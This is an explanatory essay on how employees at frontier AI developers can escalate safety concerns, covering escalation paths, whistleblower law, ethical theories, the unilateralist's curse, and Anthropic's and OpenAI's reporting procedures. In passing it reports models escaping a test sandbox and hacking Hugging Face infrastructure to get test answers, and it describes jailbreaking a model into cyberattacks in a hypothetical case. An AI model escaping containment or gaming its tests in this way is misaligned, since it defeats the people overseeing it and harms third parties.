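# How Insiders at AI Developers Can Escalate Safety Concerns, and Which Ways Are Legitimate

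## The insiders, the paths open to them, and what makes a path legitimate

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them or using them internally. Sometimes the people who run those tests or read the results come to believe that the company is about to do something dangerous anyway. They can escalate, which means taking the concern to someone inside or outside the company who has more power to act on it. Whether a way of escalating is legitimate depends on the law, the agreements the person has signed, and ethics, and these often conflict.

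*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a company trains a model that outperforms all its competitors' models. A routine internal test shows that with a bit of jailbreaking (prompting that gets around a model's refusals), the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could do tens of millions of dollars of damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to ship, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think attackers could easily get around, and it publicly misdescribes the test results. A safety researcher who worked on the test wants to tell a government agency in confidence. Writing in mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether the company had broken any law, and they doubted that the researcher would have any legal recourse if fired for reporting.

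The case gets harder if the company withholds the model from customers but uses it internally to write code and run experiments. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Mills also reported that staff are already debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

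### What insiders see, and how they differ

When a model is released, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used only inside the company produces no such signals. Governments and the public cannot reliably tell which systems a developer uses internally, what those systems can do, whether staff follow the stated safety protocols, or what worrying behavior has turned up. The internal versions can also be riskier than the public ones. Developers often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for their own research, and an internal system may have permission to change code or launch training runs. Nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live monitoring data, but much of what outsiders learn about internal AI use comes from the company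 itself or from an insider.

An insider here is anyone who has non-public knowledge of a developer's work through a role there. The roles differ a good deal.

Employees see the most but usually have the least say in decisions. A safety researcher knows the raw test results, and an engineer knows whether anyone switched the monitoring off, but neither can stop a launch. In a random sample of well-known whistleblowing cases from 1978 to 2020, *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that at least 90% of the whistleblowers were employees of the organization at fault. Roughly four-fifths of those employees were mid-level staff or executives. Contractors may do the same work with the same access, but a statute that protects "employees" may not cover them.

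Safety researchers may find the most problems yet have the weakest claim to whistleblower protection, because reporting danger is their job. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, warn that an employer can argue that such reports are "duty speech", meaning speech that is part of a person's normal work, and are therefore unprotected. State laws are inconsistent on whether duty speech is protected.

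Directors, by contrast, tend to see what management brings to the board, which can be much less than a mid-level researcher sees. But together they can halt a release or replace the chief executive. They also owe the company fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of care and loyalty. A board majority that blocks a launch is using its authority and has no need to blow the whistle. A director whom the others outvote is in a position more like an employee's.

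Auditors and outside evaluators see what the company agrees to show them. An auditor checks the company's conduct against a standard and has a duty to report the result, usually to the client. An outside evaluator tests the model itself and can rarely do more to influence the company than publish or withhold its findings, and even that choice may be restricted. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) say developers should disclose how much time and access an evaluator had, whether the developer paid, and whether there were limits on what the evaluator could reveal. Auditors can also face pressure despite their formal duty to report. In *Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 paper that much later research builds on, Near and Miceli mention a US Defense Department auditor who complained of an involuntary transfer after reporting that a contractor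 had overcharged for aircraft parts.

### The paths, from nearest to farthest

In rough order of distance from the company, an insider can turn to these:

1. **Colleague or manager:** ask whether the concern is right and whether someone already has it in hand.
2. **Internal channel:** file a report through the company's own formal route, such as a compliance team or hotline.
3. **Board:** take the matter to the directors, who can overrule management.
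4. **Public authority:** report to a regulator, an attorney general or the police, usually in confidence.
5. **Legislature:** inform a lawmaker or committee staff, who can hold hearings and change the law.
6. **Signed public statement:** warn the public under one's own name, without revealing confidential information.
7. **Resignation:** leave, silently or with public reasons.
8. **Leak:** pass confidential information to outsiders, often a journalist, without permission and outside the routes the law protects.
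9. **Sabotage:** deliberately damage or obstruct the work.

People do tend to move outward along this list. In Beri and Baker's sample half of the first reports went to someone outside the organization, and over 80% of the last ones did. But half of these people *started* outside, so the list is no fixed sequence. (The sample comes from lists of famous whistleblowers, so it probably undercounts concerns that a manager quietly resolved.)

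AI insiders have often taken concerns outside their companies recently. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,300 signatures from frontier-lab employees on a public letter in July 2026. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders, has documented 22 cases at AI and technology companies. Sixteen are anonymous, all from the twelve months to February 2026. The group concludes that anonymous reporting, much of it through journalists, now far outpaces disclosure under a person's own name. These counts exclude concerns that stayed inside a company, so they don't show how often internal channels worked.

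Legal protection depends partly on who receives the report. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) sorts recipients into the employer, government bodies and the public. In the United States, whistleblower statutes for private-sector staff mostly cover reports to the employer or government bodies. International standards also allow for public disclosure when the danger is urgent and grave. Ganz and Koch consider this so foreign to American law that they advise against even proposing it.

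### What counts as whistleblowing

Researchers most often use Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing, in which a current or former member of an organization discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the employer's control to someone who may be able to do something about them. Whistleblowers lack the authority to stop the practice themselves, so they must persuade someone who has it.

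Scholars disagree about who must receive a report for it to count as whistleblowing. Some count only disclosures to outsiders. Near and Miceli also count internal reports, because a report to anyone shows that somebody knows about the wrongdoing and means to stop it. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* defines a whistleblower as someone who goes to a party, internal or external, whom he or she is not authorized to contact. Under that definition, a researcher who uses the company hotline as the handbook directs is not a whistleblower. Near and Miceli's broader definition is more useful for AI developers, because internal and external reports are often stages of the same dispute.

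Even the broad definition excludes suggesting improvements to a lawful practice one merely dislikes, and leaving silently, which economists and sociologists call "exit" as opposed to "voice". Near and Miceli also separate whistleblowing from acts meant to harm the organization, such as theft or deliberately restricting output, and sabotage belongs in the same category.

News coverage uses "whistleblower" more loosely. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, applies it to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026 with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later. His warning was about the direction of the whole industry, so it fits Near and Miceli's definition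 only if building such systems is itself the wrongful practice. Kumar and Santoro's definition, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, comes closer to covering such cases because it includes misconduct that is only a *potential* danger to the public interest, but it still requires misconduct or a breach of democratic procedure.

### Three senses of "legitimate"

People who argue over whether an insider acted legitimately are often using the word in different senses.

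One sense of legitimacy is legal, and it distinguishes statements the law permits from those it also protects. An employee may lawfully criticize the company's plans on television, but in most American workplaces the company may lawfully fire the employee for it. A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from retaliation because the person making it, its content and its recipient all qualify.

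A path can also be legitimate in a contractual sense, meaning that the insider's agreements and the company's policies allow it. The two most important kinds of contract are confidentiality agreements (NDAs), which forbid revealing the company's non-public information, and non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticizing the company, even on the basis of widely known facts. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that courts sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but that the contract can still deter people. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have breached the agreements they had signed.

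The remaining sense of legitimacy is moral. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, observes that philosophers often treat whistleblowing as wrong until justified, while what whistleblowers suffer makes it look like heroism beyond the call of duty. Whistleblowing seems wrong because it can conflict with loyalty and promises of secrecy. According to the harm-preventing view, it is justified if it eventually prevents serious harm, but an insider cannot know beforehand whether it will. The philosopher Davis defends another view, in which the justification depends on the insider's own share of the guilt. This view fits the researcher in the opening case rather well, since the company is misusing the researcher's own test results to reassure the public.

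The senses come apart in each pairing.

Company rules and the law can treat the same report differently. In July 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that the company's agreements required its consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities. An SEC rule bars companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations. If the employees described the agreements correctly, someone who reported suspected fraud without the company's consent would have broken the contract but not the law. A company may also invite staff to report breaches of its safety framework, its published rules for testing models and managing severe risks. But AIWI warns that internal policies do not usually create enforceable rights, and standard American employment terms allow management to dismiss an employee who makes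 such a report.

In 2024, news broke that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it or else lose their vested equity, which is pay they had already earned. The company apologized and said it would not enforce the terms. Someone who signed and then criticized OpenAI using only public facts would have breached the agreement, but it is hard to see whom they would have wronged. A promise carries little moral weight when a company extracts it by threatening to take away pay the employee has already earned.

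*Law and morality.* LawAI imagines a model that, with a little jailbreaking, gives extremely effective help to someone making a bioweapon. The company deploys it anyway, and a tester alerts the government through the proper channels. Few people would call the tester's act wrong. But California's general whistleblower statute would protect the tester only if the company had violated some law or regulation, even though it protects an employee who reports a trivial breach of a minor rule.

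### Why AI is a hard case for whistleblowing law

Most whistleblowing law developed to address wrongs that are already illegal and under way. Beri and Baker's cases fit this pattern. The most common types were fraud and safety violations, the wrongdoing was ongoing in 80% of cases, and at least 90% of the whistleblowers understood its general scope and nature. AI insiders are often concerned about something that is not illegal, has not happened yet, and is unclear in its scope and nature.

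First, the conduct may be lawful. Bommasani and colleagues observed in June 2025 that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy might violate no existing law. That gap has since narrowed, mainly through California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, but much of it remains. Ganz and Koch still listed it in July 2026 among the main mismatches between whistleblower statutes and AI. SB 53 protects reports of danger only if the risk is of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The cost of the cyberattack in the opening case would fall far short of that amount. Trade secret law has a similar gap. Since 2016 a federal statute has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An insider who needs secret test data to prove that lawful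 conduct is dangerous cannot count on that immunity.

Statutes commonly require "reasonable cause to believe", meaning that a reasonable person with the same facts could hold the belief, even if it turns out to be wrong. This standard is workable for a forged invoice, but uncertainty makes it much harder to apply to a model's behavior. Bommasani and colleagues find no rigorous science of evaluation yet, and experts disagree about the size of the risk. In a 2022 survey that Fortune cites, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5%. A 5% chance of that is an enormous danger, but a researcher who gives this estimate still believes the outcome probably won't happen, and the estimate doesn't point to a particular act by a particular company.

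Most of the harm also lies in the future, so insiders often have no victim or damage to show an investigator. But they can now point to incidents as well as forecasts, because models under internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI have taken unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face.

LawAI gives two good reasons not to protect every disclosure about AI risk. A rival could obtain a developer's secrets by hiring the employee who knew them, and public details of a dangerous capability could help somebody reproduce it. The usual compromise is to protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety, made inside the company or to the authorities, even if no one has broken a law. Illinois has such a standard, New York has a similar one, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress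 in 2025, would apply one to AI nationally. Federal employees have had such protection for decades, and Tech Policy Press' *Congress can get AI whistleblower protection right on its first try* notes that courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up. The danger must still be specific, and Bullock and Arnold accept that the bill would probably not protect fears of highly speculative future harm. A researcher who can name the test, the threshold and the false statement would have a much better claim than one who, like Coxon, fears where the race is heading.

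## Testing a concern and deciding how far it warrants going

An insider who finds something alarming has to first work out what kind of problem it is, because that determines what evidence they need and who could act. Concerns at frontier developers fall into four kinds: a breach of law, a breach of the company's own safety framework, a specific danger that breaks no law, and disagreement with the company's strategy. One event can raise several at once.

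### Four kinds of concern and the evidence for each

An insider who suspects a breach of law needs a rule and an act that falls under it. The insider has to be able to say who did what, on what date, and which record shows it. Most statutes require only a reasonable belief, so the insider seldom has to prove the breach, but the description has to be detailed enough for a lawyer to identify the rule.

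A company breaches its safety framework when it breaks a commitment in it. To show this, the insider needs the version of the framework that applied on the day (companies revise them), the test result or evidence that nobody ran the test, and the decision management then took. The breach is plain if the framework requires a certain test before internal use and nobody ran it. But if the framework requires "adequate" safeguards, people can disagree about whether there was a breach, and the insider's real complaint may be that the framework is weak. In California a breach may also be illegal, because SB 53 requires the largest developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

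An AI developer can create a danger without breaking any law or company rule. William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, raised this problem at a Senate hearing in September 2024. According to Untold Mag, he wanted legal protection for insiders who flag lawful acts that endanger the public, and a list of government contacts able to understand such reports. An insider raising this kind of concern needs evidence of what the model can do, who could use that ability (or how the model could act by itself), which safeguards could prevent harm, and how much damage would follow. The insider should also compare the model's abilities with what people can already do without it, because a model that explains a well-known attack may add very little to the danger.

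Strategic disagreements include thinking that the company is racing too fast or should turn down a customer. For example, AIWI reports that Anthropic engineers voiced concern internally in January 2026 after the Pentagon asked the company to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Official reporting channels tend to exclude these disagreements. Twin Cities Business' *What Makes Someone Blow the Whistle?* quotes a US government reporting tool's instruction not to submit policy disputes or management disagreements. A strategic disagreement may still be an insider's most important concern, but it depends more on arguments than on records, and the insider can usually make those arguments from public facts.

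In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, a researcher works at a company that has shipped a model capable of cyberattacks and misdescribed its test results. The researcher has several kinds of concern. The false description may be illegal, the weak safeguards may breach the framework, and the model's ability to attack infrastructure is dangerous even if neither of those is true. If the researcher also thinks the company shouldn't be competing to build such models, that argument belongs in a separate document, because a reader who rejects it may then dismiss the test results too.

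### Separating what was seen from what was inferred

Suppose this researcher writes that management knowingly shipped a model that will let criminals shut down the power grid. Only a small part of this is observation. The researcher saw the model plan and carry out an attack in a test environment, in some number of attempts, after a particular jailbreak. The researcher is inferring that attackers could get around the new safeguards, until somebody tries it. The researcher is also inferring that management knew, unless the researcher sent them the result or saw them discuss it. The claim that the model will let criminals shut down the grid is a forecast.

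In a more useful note, the writer puts each claim on its own line with its source and date, gives a rough probability for each inference, and lists the facts that would prove them wrong. For example, another team may have repeated the test and got a different result, or management may have added a safeguard after a meeting the writer did not attend. Junior staff most need to list such facts, since they often see the raw results and never hear what happened next.

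The same care helps with incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox (a closed test environment), exploited an unknown software flaw and broke in to get the answers to the test they were taking. An engineer who saw the logs of such an attack could report the intrusion as fact. The engineer should label any explanation of why the models did it, or any prediction of whether they would do it again after a fix, as interpretation.

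Recipients often judge a report by the person who makes it. *The Sound of Silence*, a literature review from the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada, notes that experts find the line between a warranted report and an exaggerated one "thin and fuzzy", partly because they judge by the whistleblower's perceived motives. Motive is a poor guide to whether a model is dangerous, because a resentful engineer can have an accurate log.

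The easiest check is to ask a colleague who has the same access but different data. If that is too risky, an insider can use AIWI's *Third Opinion*, a service for people who want an expert view without revealing confidential information. The insider sends a question through an anonymous tool, helps choose independent experts, and gets their answers through AIWI. Those who are still worried afterwards get help finding a specialized lawyer, and AIWI warns that most insiders look for support far too late. Because the experts don't see the underlying data, they can judge whether such a result would be alarming, but not whether it is correct. Even a carefully phrased question may reveal more than the insider intends.

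Even after these checks, an insider may only be able to estimate how likely it is that the concern is correct. This makes it harder to judge ethically how far to take it, because the best-known tests for whistleblowing grew out of cases about cars and rockets.

### When ethics permits speaking out, and when it requires it

Richard De George, a business ethicist, proposed the most widely taught test in an article on the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in rear-end collisions. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces the test in De George's words. As a rule of thumb, workers in a large corporation may go public about the safety of a product if:

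1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. they have told their superiors; and
3. getting no satisfaction there, they have exhausted the internal channels, including the board.

De George thinks they have a *duty* to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. they have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong; and
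5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

Suppose an insider believes that a release carries a 2% chance of killing 10,000 people. The expected toll of 200 deaths is serious, but by far the most likely outcome is that nobody dies, and De George's first condition concerns harm that the product *will* do. It seems reasonable to read the condition as covering serious risks, since otherwise insiders could never justifiably warn of an unlikely disaster. But the conditions do not specify how likely the disaster must be. Meeting the third condition by exhausting every channel may also take weeks, and a model that the company already uses internally could do harm before then.

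The conditions for a duty to speak are much harder to meet. Impartial experts disagree about the size of AI risks, so few insiders will have documents that would convince any reasonable observer. Fewer still will have strong evidence that going public would work. De George's test therefore often permits an AI insider to speak but almost never requires it, however large the possible catastrophe. De George also wrote about products, and a model used only inside the company is not obviously a product. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* teaches a version that covers harm through a "product or policy", which fits internal use better.

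The philosopher Sissela Bok argues in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities* (1980) that whistleblowing combines dissent, a breach of loyalty and an accusation, and that each brings its own obligations. As dissenters, whistleblowers must get their facts right and consider whether speaking out would benefit the public. Because they are breaching loyalty, they should first try alternatives that do less damage to colleagues. They also owe fairness to the people they accuse, and should examine their own motives.

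People disagree about how much weight loyalty deserves. Ronald Duska argues that a company isn't the kind of thing anyone can owe loyalty to, according to a textbook guide from Oxford University Press. Even if he is right, an AI researcher has made promises to colleagues who will bear the consequences, so Bok's advice to try gentler routes first still holds.

The accusation is the hardest part to assess when a catastrophe is uncertain. Bok requires a present or imminent threat, and holds that risks far in the future lack both urgency and a close enough link to particular people. A warning that competition among all the laboratories will end badly lacks both, while a warning that a named executive approved internal use of a model after it failed a containment test has both. Other cases fall in between, such as a 10% chance of disaster within two years from a system that several companies are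 building. An insider cannot tell from Bok's criteria whether such a threat is imminent or whom to accuse.

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Michael Davis (1996) argued that the standard theory conflicts with what is known about actual whistleblowers. They suffer heavily for speaking out, often act when there is no longer any harm to prevent, and frequently fail. His main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger and later testified before the commission that investigated the disaster, when it was too late to save the crew.

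Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. Under this view, insiders must reveal what they know if they learned it through their work, belong to the organization voluntarily, and correctly and justifiably believe both that the organization is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that their own work will contribute to it unless they speak. Jing explains in *Speaking Truth to Power?* that complicity is wrong whatever the consequences, so the duty does not require evidence that disclosure will succeed.

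Davis's theory handles uncertainty better than De George's test in one respect. If gambling with strangers' lives is itself wrong, the company does wrong even when no one is harmed. But Davis does not say how likely harm must be before an ordinary business risk becomes a wrongful gamble. The theory also seems too narrow for a danger to millions of people. The researcher whose results the company misused has a duty to speak, but a colleague on an unrelated project who knows the same facts may have none.

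Many insiders will be unsure whether their own work contributed at all. Barry (2005), writing about responsibility for deprivation, argues that ethics should not borrow the criminal courts' standard of proof, because falsely holding someone responsible does more harm in court than in moral deliberation. An engineer who probably built part of the dangerous system can't dismiss the question of responsibility because some doubt remains.

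### The unilateralist's curse

De George, Bok and Davis all consider one person making one decision. At a frontier developer, a hundred people may see the same test result, and any one of them can publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that in such situations harmful acts happen too often, even if everyone means well and nobody is biased. Each person estimates the value of acting with some error, and whoever has the most favorable estimate acts. The more people there are, the further that estimate is likely to be above the true value. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

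Suppose a disclosure would do more harm than good. If each of *N* insiders has an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one discloses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For illustration, if 100 insiders each have a 2% chance of error, the chance of a harmful disclosure is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

Now suppose each insider must first persuade a separate reviewer, who independently makes the same mistake 2% of the time. The chance that both are wrong is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, so the chance of at least one harmful disclosure falls to 1 − 0.9996^100, or about 4%.

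An improvement this large depends on the reviewers being independent. If each reviewer has read the same flawed report as the insider and repeats the insider's mistake half the time, the chance of a harmful disclosure is 63%. At the extreme, all 100 insiders rely on one test and are either all right or all wrong. The curse then disappears, because the chance of a harmful disclosure is just 2%, but reviewers who rely on the same test can't lower it further. A skeptical reviewer from another team is therefore more useful than several friends from the insider's own team.

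Insiders who can't consult anyone can still set a higher threshold for acting. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people assume everyone else in the same position has decided against acting, and estimate the value of acting on that basis. In their model, someone who is the only person able to act should do so whenever the estimated value is above zero, but if four people are able to act, each should do so only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. Simpler rules include deferring to existing laws and institutions, or imagining a majority vote among everyone able to act and following the result.

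Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War is the obvious objection, since colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history doesn't clearly favor conformity. They answer the objection by saying that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the imaginary vote could include outsiders. They also accept that where other forces already hold people back, the curse may bring the total amount of action closer to the right level. Contracts, equity and careers hold AI insiders back, and POGO's *Caught Between Conscience and Career* reports that fear of reprisal and a sense of futility are the main reasons employees in all sectors stay silent. The curse therefore gives AI insiders good reason to get a second opinion, but only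 weak reason to say nothing.

How much evidence an insider needs also depends on what happens after they act. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. Similarly, an insider can send a confidential report to a board or regulator on fairly modest evidence, since someone will check it before anything irreversible happens. But nobody can check or recall technical details once they are public. Armstrong thinks the unilateralist's curse is strongest for unlikely disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI is all three. The warning is mainly for companies that launch products, however. If several developers could release a dangerous kind of model, the one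 most optimistic about its safety will tend to go first, and an insider who objects is helping to correct that error.

### When everyone waits for someone else

People also commonly do too little about a concern. Malmstrom (2011) examined a 1975 embezzlement case at the US Air Force Academy in which many people allegedly disregarded warnings about the officer responsible. Malmstrom analyzed whistleblowing as a situation in which each person's sensible choice leads to a bad result for the group.

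Game theorists call one version the volunteer's dilemma. Everyone gains *b* if at least one person reports, but each person who reports loses *c*. In the equilibrium where everyone reports with the same probability, each person is indifferent between reporting and waiting, so the chance that all the others stay silent must equal *c*/*b*. With *N* insiders, the chance that nobody reports is then (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)). Adding witnesses makes a report less likely, because each expects another to make it. If *c* is half of *b*, the chance that nobody reports is 25% with two insiders and almost 50% with a hundred.

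The 87% calculation leaves this out because it assumes that people decide without considering what others will do. At a real company, both errors can occur over the same test result. Insiders can reduce the waiting by asking directly who has reported the problem and agreeing on who will report it and when. A joint report also spreads the burden of reporting.

Too much review also keeps valid concerns from being reported. If five reviewers must all approve a justified report, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, they will block it about 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the person most pessimistic about acting decides for the group.

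### Comparing two paths

Once an insider has tested a concern, a rough calculation can help them choose between paths. The value of a path is *p* × *q* × *H* − *D*, where *p* is the chance that the concern is right, *q* is the chance that the path corrects the problem if the concern is right, *H* is the harm that correction would avert, and *D* is the harm the disclosure itself would do.

Suppose a safety researcher is choosing between taking a test result to the board and publishing it in full. All the numbers here are invented. The concern has a 30% chance of being right, and correcting the problem would avert 1,000 units of harm. The board has a 10% chance of fixing it, and telling the board does 1 unit of harm. Publishing has a 25% chance of forcing a fix but does 30 units of harm, because rivals and attackers can read the details too. The expected net benefit is 0.3 × 0.10 × 1,000 −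 1 = 29 units for telling the board and 0.3 × 0.25 × 1,000 − 30 = 45 units for publishing, so publishing is the better option on these numbers.

The table gives the point at which each input, changed alone, reverses that answer.

| Input | Starting value | The board path wins if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the concern is right | 30% | below 19% |
| Harm averted | 1,000 | below 644 |
| Chance publication corrects it | 25% | below 20% |
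| Chance the board corrects it | 10% | above 15% |
| Harm done by publication | 30 | above 46 |

The estimated chances of correction deserve the most scrutiny, because a few percentage points either way reverse the result and an insider usually has little evidence for them. The chance of being right and the size of the harm are the same on both paths, so they matter only to the extent that one path is more likely to fix the problem. If publication were no more likely than the board to fix it, publication would be the worse choice however large the harm.

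For a true catastrophe, the comparison can depend on differences in probability too small for anyone to estimate. If the harm averted is a million units, publication comes out ahead when its chance of working is just a hundredth of a percentage point higher than the board's. Disclosure may also do catastrophic harm if the published details would help someone build the same dangerous system. When the stakes are this high, the insider should concentrate on which path is more likely to work and on whether disclosure could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent.

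Changing the form of the disclosure can help more than refining the estimates. If the researcher published the conclusion without the technical details, the chance of a fix might drop to 20% and the harm to 5 units. The expected value would then be 0.3 × 0.20 × 1,000 − 5 = 55, which is higher than for full publication.

The researcher can also try the board first and publish in full only if that fails. If the board's answer persuades the researcher to drop a mistaken concern half the time, this approach is worth about 78, far more than either path alone, because it adds a second chance of a fix and avoids some needless disclosures. But if the chance that publication would still be possible and effective after the board answers is below about one half, publishing at once is worth more.

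## Raising a concern inside the company

Most insiders first raise a concern with the people they work with. Three-quarters of the whistleblowers who won SEC awards in 2021 had first tried to fix the problem inside their companies, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*, which is part of a campaign to make developers publish their reporting policies. In Beri and Baker's sample of famous cases, only half began internally. A manager can settle many concerns quickly, and a formal report is for cases where the manager doesn't or is part of the problem.

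Companies handle formal reports differently. Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough of their rules to show what they promise at each step.

### A report at Anthropic

In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic lists three internal channels for safety concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic first published a procedure for the RSP channel in December 2025 and revised it internally in February 2026. The revision, published on March 24, added reporting channels and a way to ask informally about a possible breach. The company's change log, which runs to late May, lists no later revision. The RSP itself has since changed, and the commitments that the procedure must meet are now in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026),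 in force since July 8.

Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models in Risk Reports. At least 200 employees get the unredacted text, so they can object if the public version hides something important. For the most capable models, the RSP requires an outside review if the redactions would prevent an outside researcher from judging the risk. An employee who has read the full report might think the public version hides something important and find that nobody has arranged an outside review.

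**Asking informally.** The employee can first ask whether these redactions trigger the review. Asking is quick and may clear up a misunderstanding. But the RSP's promises to investigate and to inform the board apply to reports, so an employee who wants an investigation or wants the board informed should file a report.

An employee can raise a concern by name or anonymously. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) noted that Anthropic takes anonymous concerns through NAVEX, an outside hotline provider. The employee can file from a private device, even after leaving the company, and gets a password for exchanging messages without giving a name. The employee may still be identifiable, because perhaps 200 people have read the unredacted report, and far fewer will have argued with a colleague about the redactions.

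At Anthropic, the report goes by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who carries out and interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy. The RSO also approves decisions to develop and deploy models, and so could end up judging a complaint about a decision they approved. To address this, Anthropic gives staff a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. This is better than the December 2025 procedure, which sent such reports to Anthropic's president.

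Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any problems it confirms and document its findings, but its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets no specific deadline. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. It hears promptly only about reports that Anthropic has substantiated and that involve a material safety risk. So whoever decides whether a report is substantiated also strongly influences whether directors learn of it before a release.

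In this example, the review becomes mandatory if the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors) judges the redactions to be significant, so the employee has to persuade only one of them. But if all of them disagree with the employee, Anthropic can skip the review without breaking the RSP.

The channel is also narrow in scope. AIWI pointed out that it covers only RSP breaches, and that Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished policies. The February 2026 rewrite of the RSP separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations if its competitors do not. An employee who is concerned that the company's security falls short of those recommendations therefore has no breach to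 report. An RSP breach is also not necessarily illegal in California, because Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53.

### OpenAI's two tracks

The Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) adopted on January 12 is much broader. It applies to contractors as well as employees, and covers everything from harassment to unsafe models. But OpenAI handles reports of misconduct very differently from what it calls AI safety concerns.

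OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews those involved and works out whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator then discusses the findings with departments such as HR and presents them to the appropriate manager so that they can agree on the outcome. The person who made the report gets an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. For some types of cases, including retaliation, OpenAI may check in with them again 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

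OpenAI reviews AI safety concerns through a process that it states is "not considered a formal investigation". The Compliance team and subject matter experts ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may conclude that the right people are doing so, or pass the matter to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI sets no deadline for the review but promises to tell the person who raised the concern when it is over. It says it prefers ordinary discussion because safety questions take a lot of context to evaluate. That is a fair reason, since an investigator trained on expense fraud can't judge whether a jailbreak matters. But because the review looks at who is deciding and what information they have, it can end without anyone checking whether the decision itself is right.

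It therefore matters which track a report is on, and the boundary is odd. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework (its safety framework) as an example of an AI safety concern, but it classes *intentional* violations of its AI safety policies, and any violation of AI safety law, as misconduct. If a team skips a required test by mistake, a report about it may get only a review, while a deliberate skip calls for an investigation. Under SB 53, even the mistake may be illegal and so count as misconduct. A reporter who wants an investigation has good reason to name the rule, give any evidence that the breach was deliberate, and ask which track the report is on.

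AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer. AIWI had made 13 recommendations about the previous version, and judged that the new one at least partly addressed eight, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. AIWI still found no way to appeal, no clear evidence that Compliance is independent of executives, and no assurance that OpenAI won't use attorney-client privilege to keep its discussions of a report out of a later retaliation case.

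### The minimum that SB 53 requires

California requires "large frontier developers" to provide an internal channel through which certain employees can report concerns anonymously. These developers are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can use the channel if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules.

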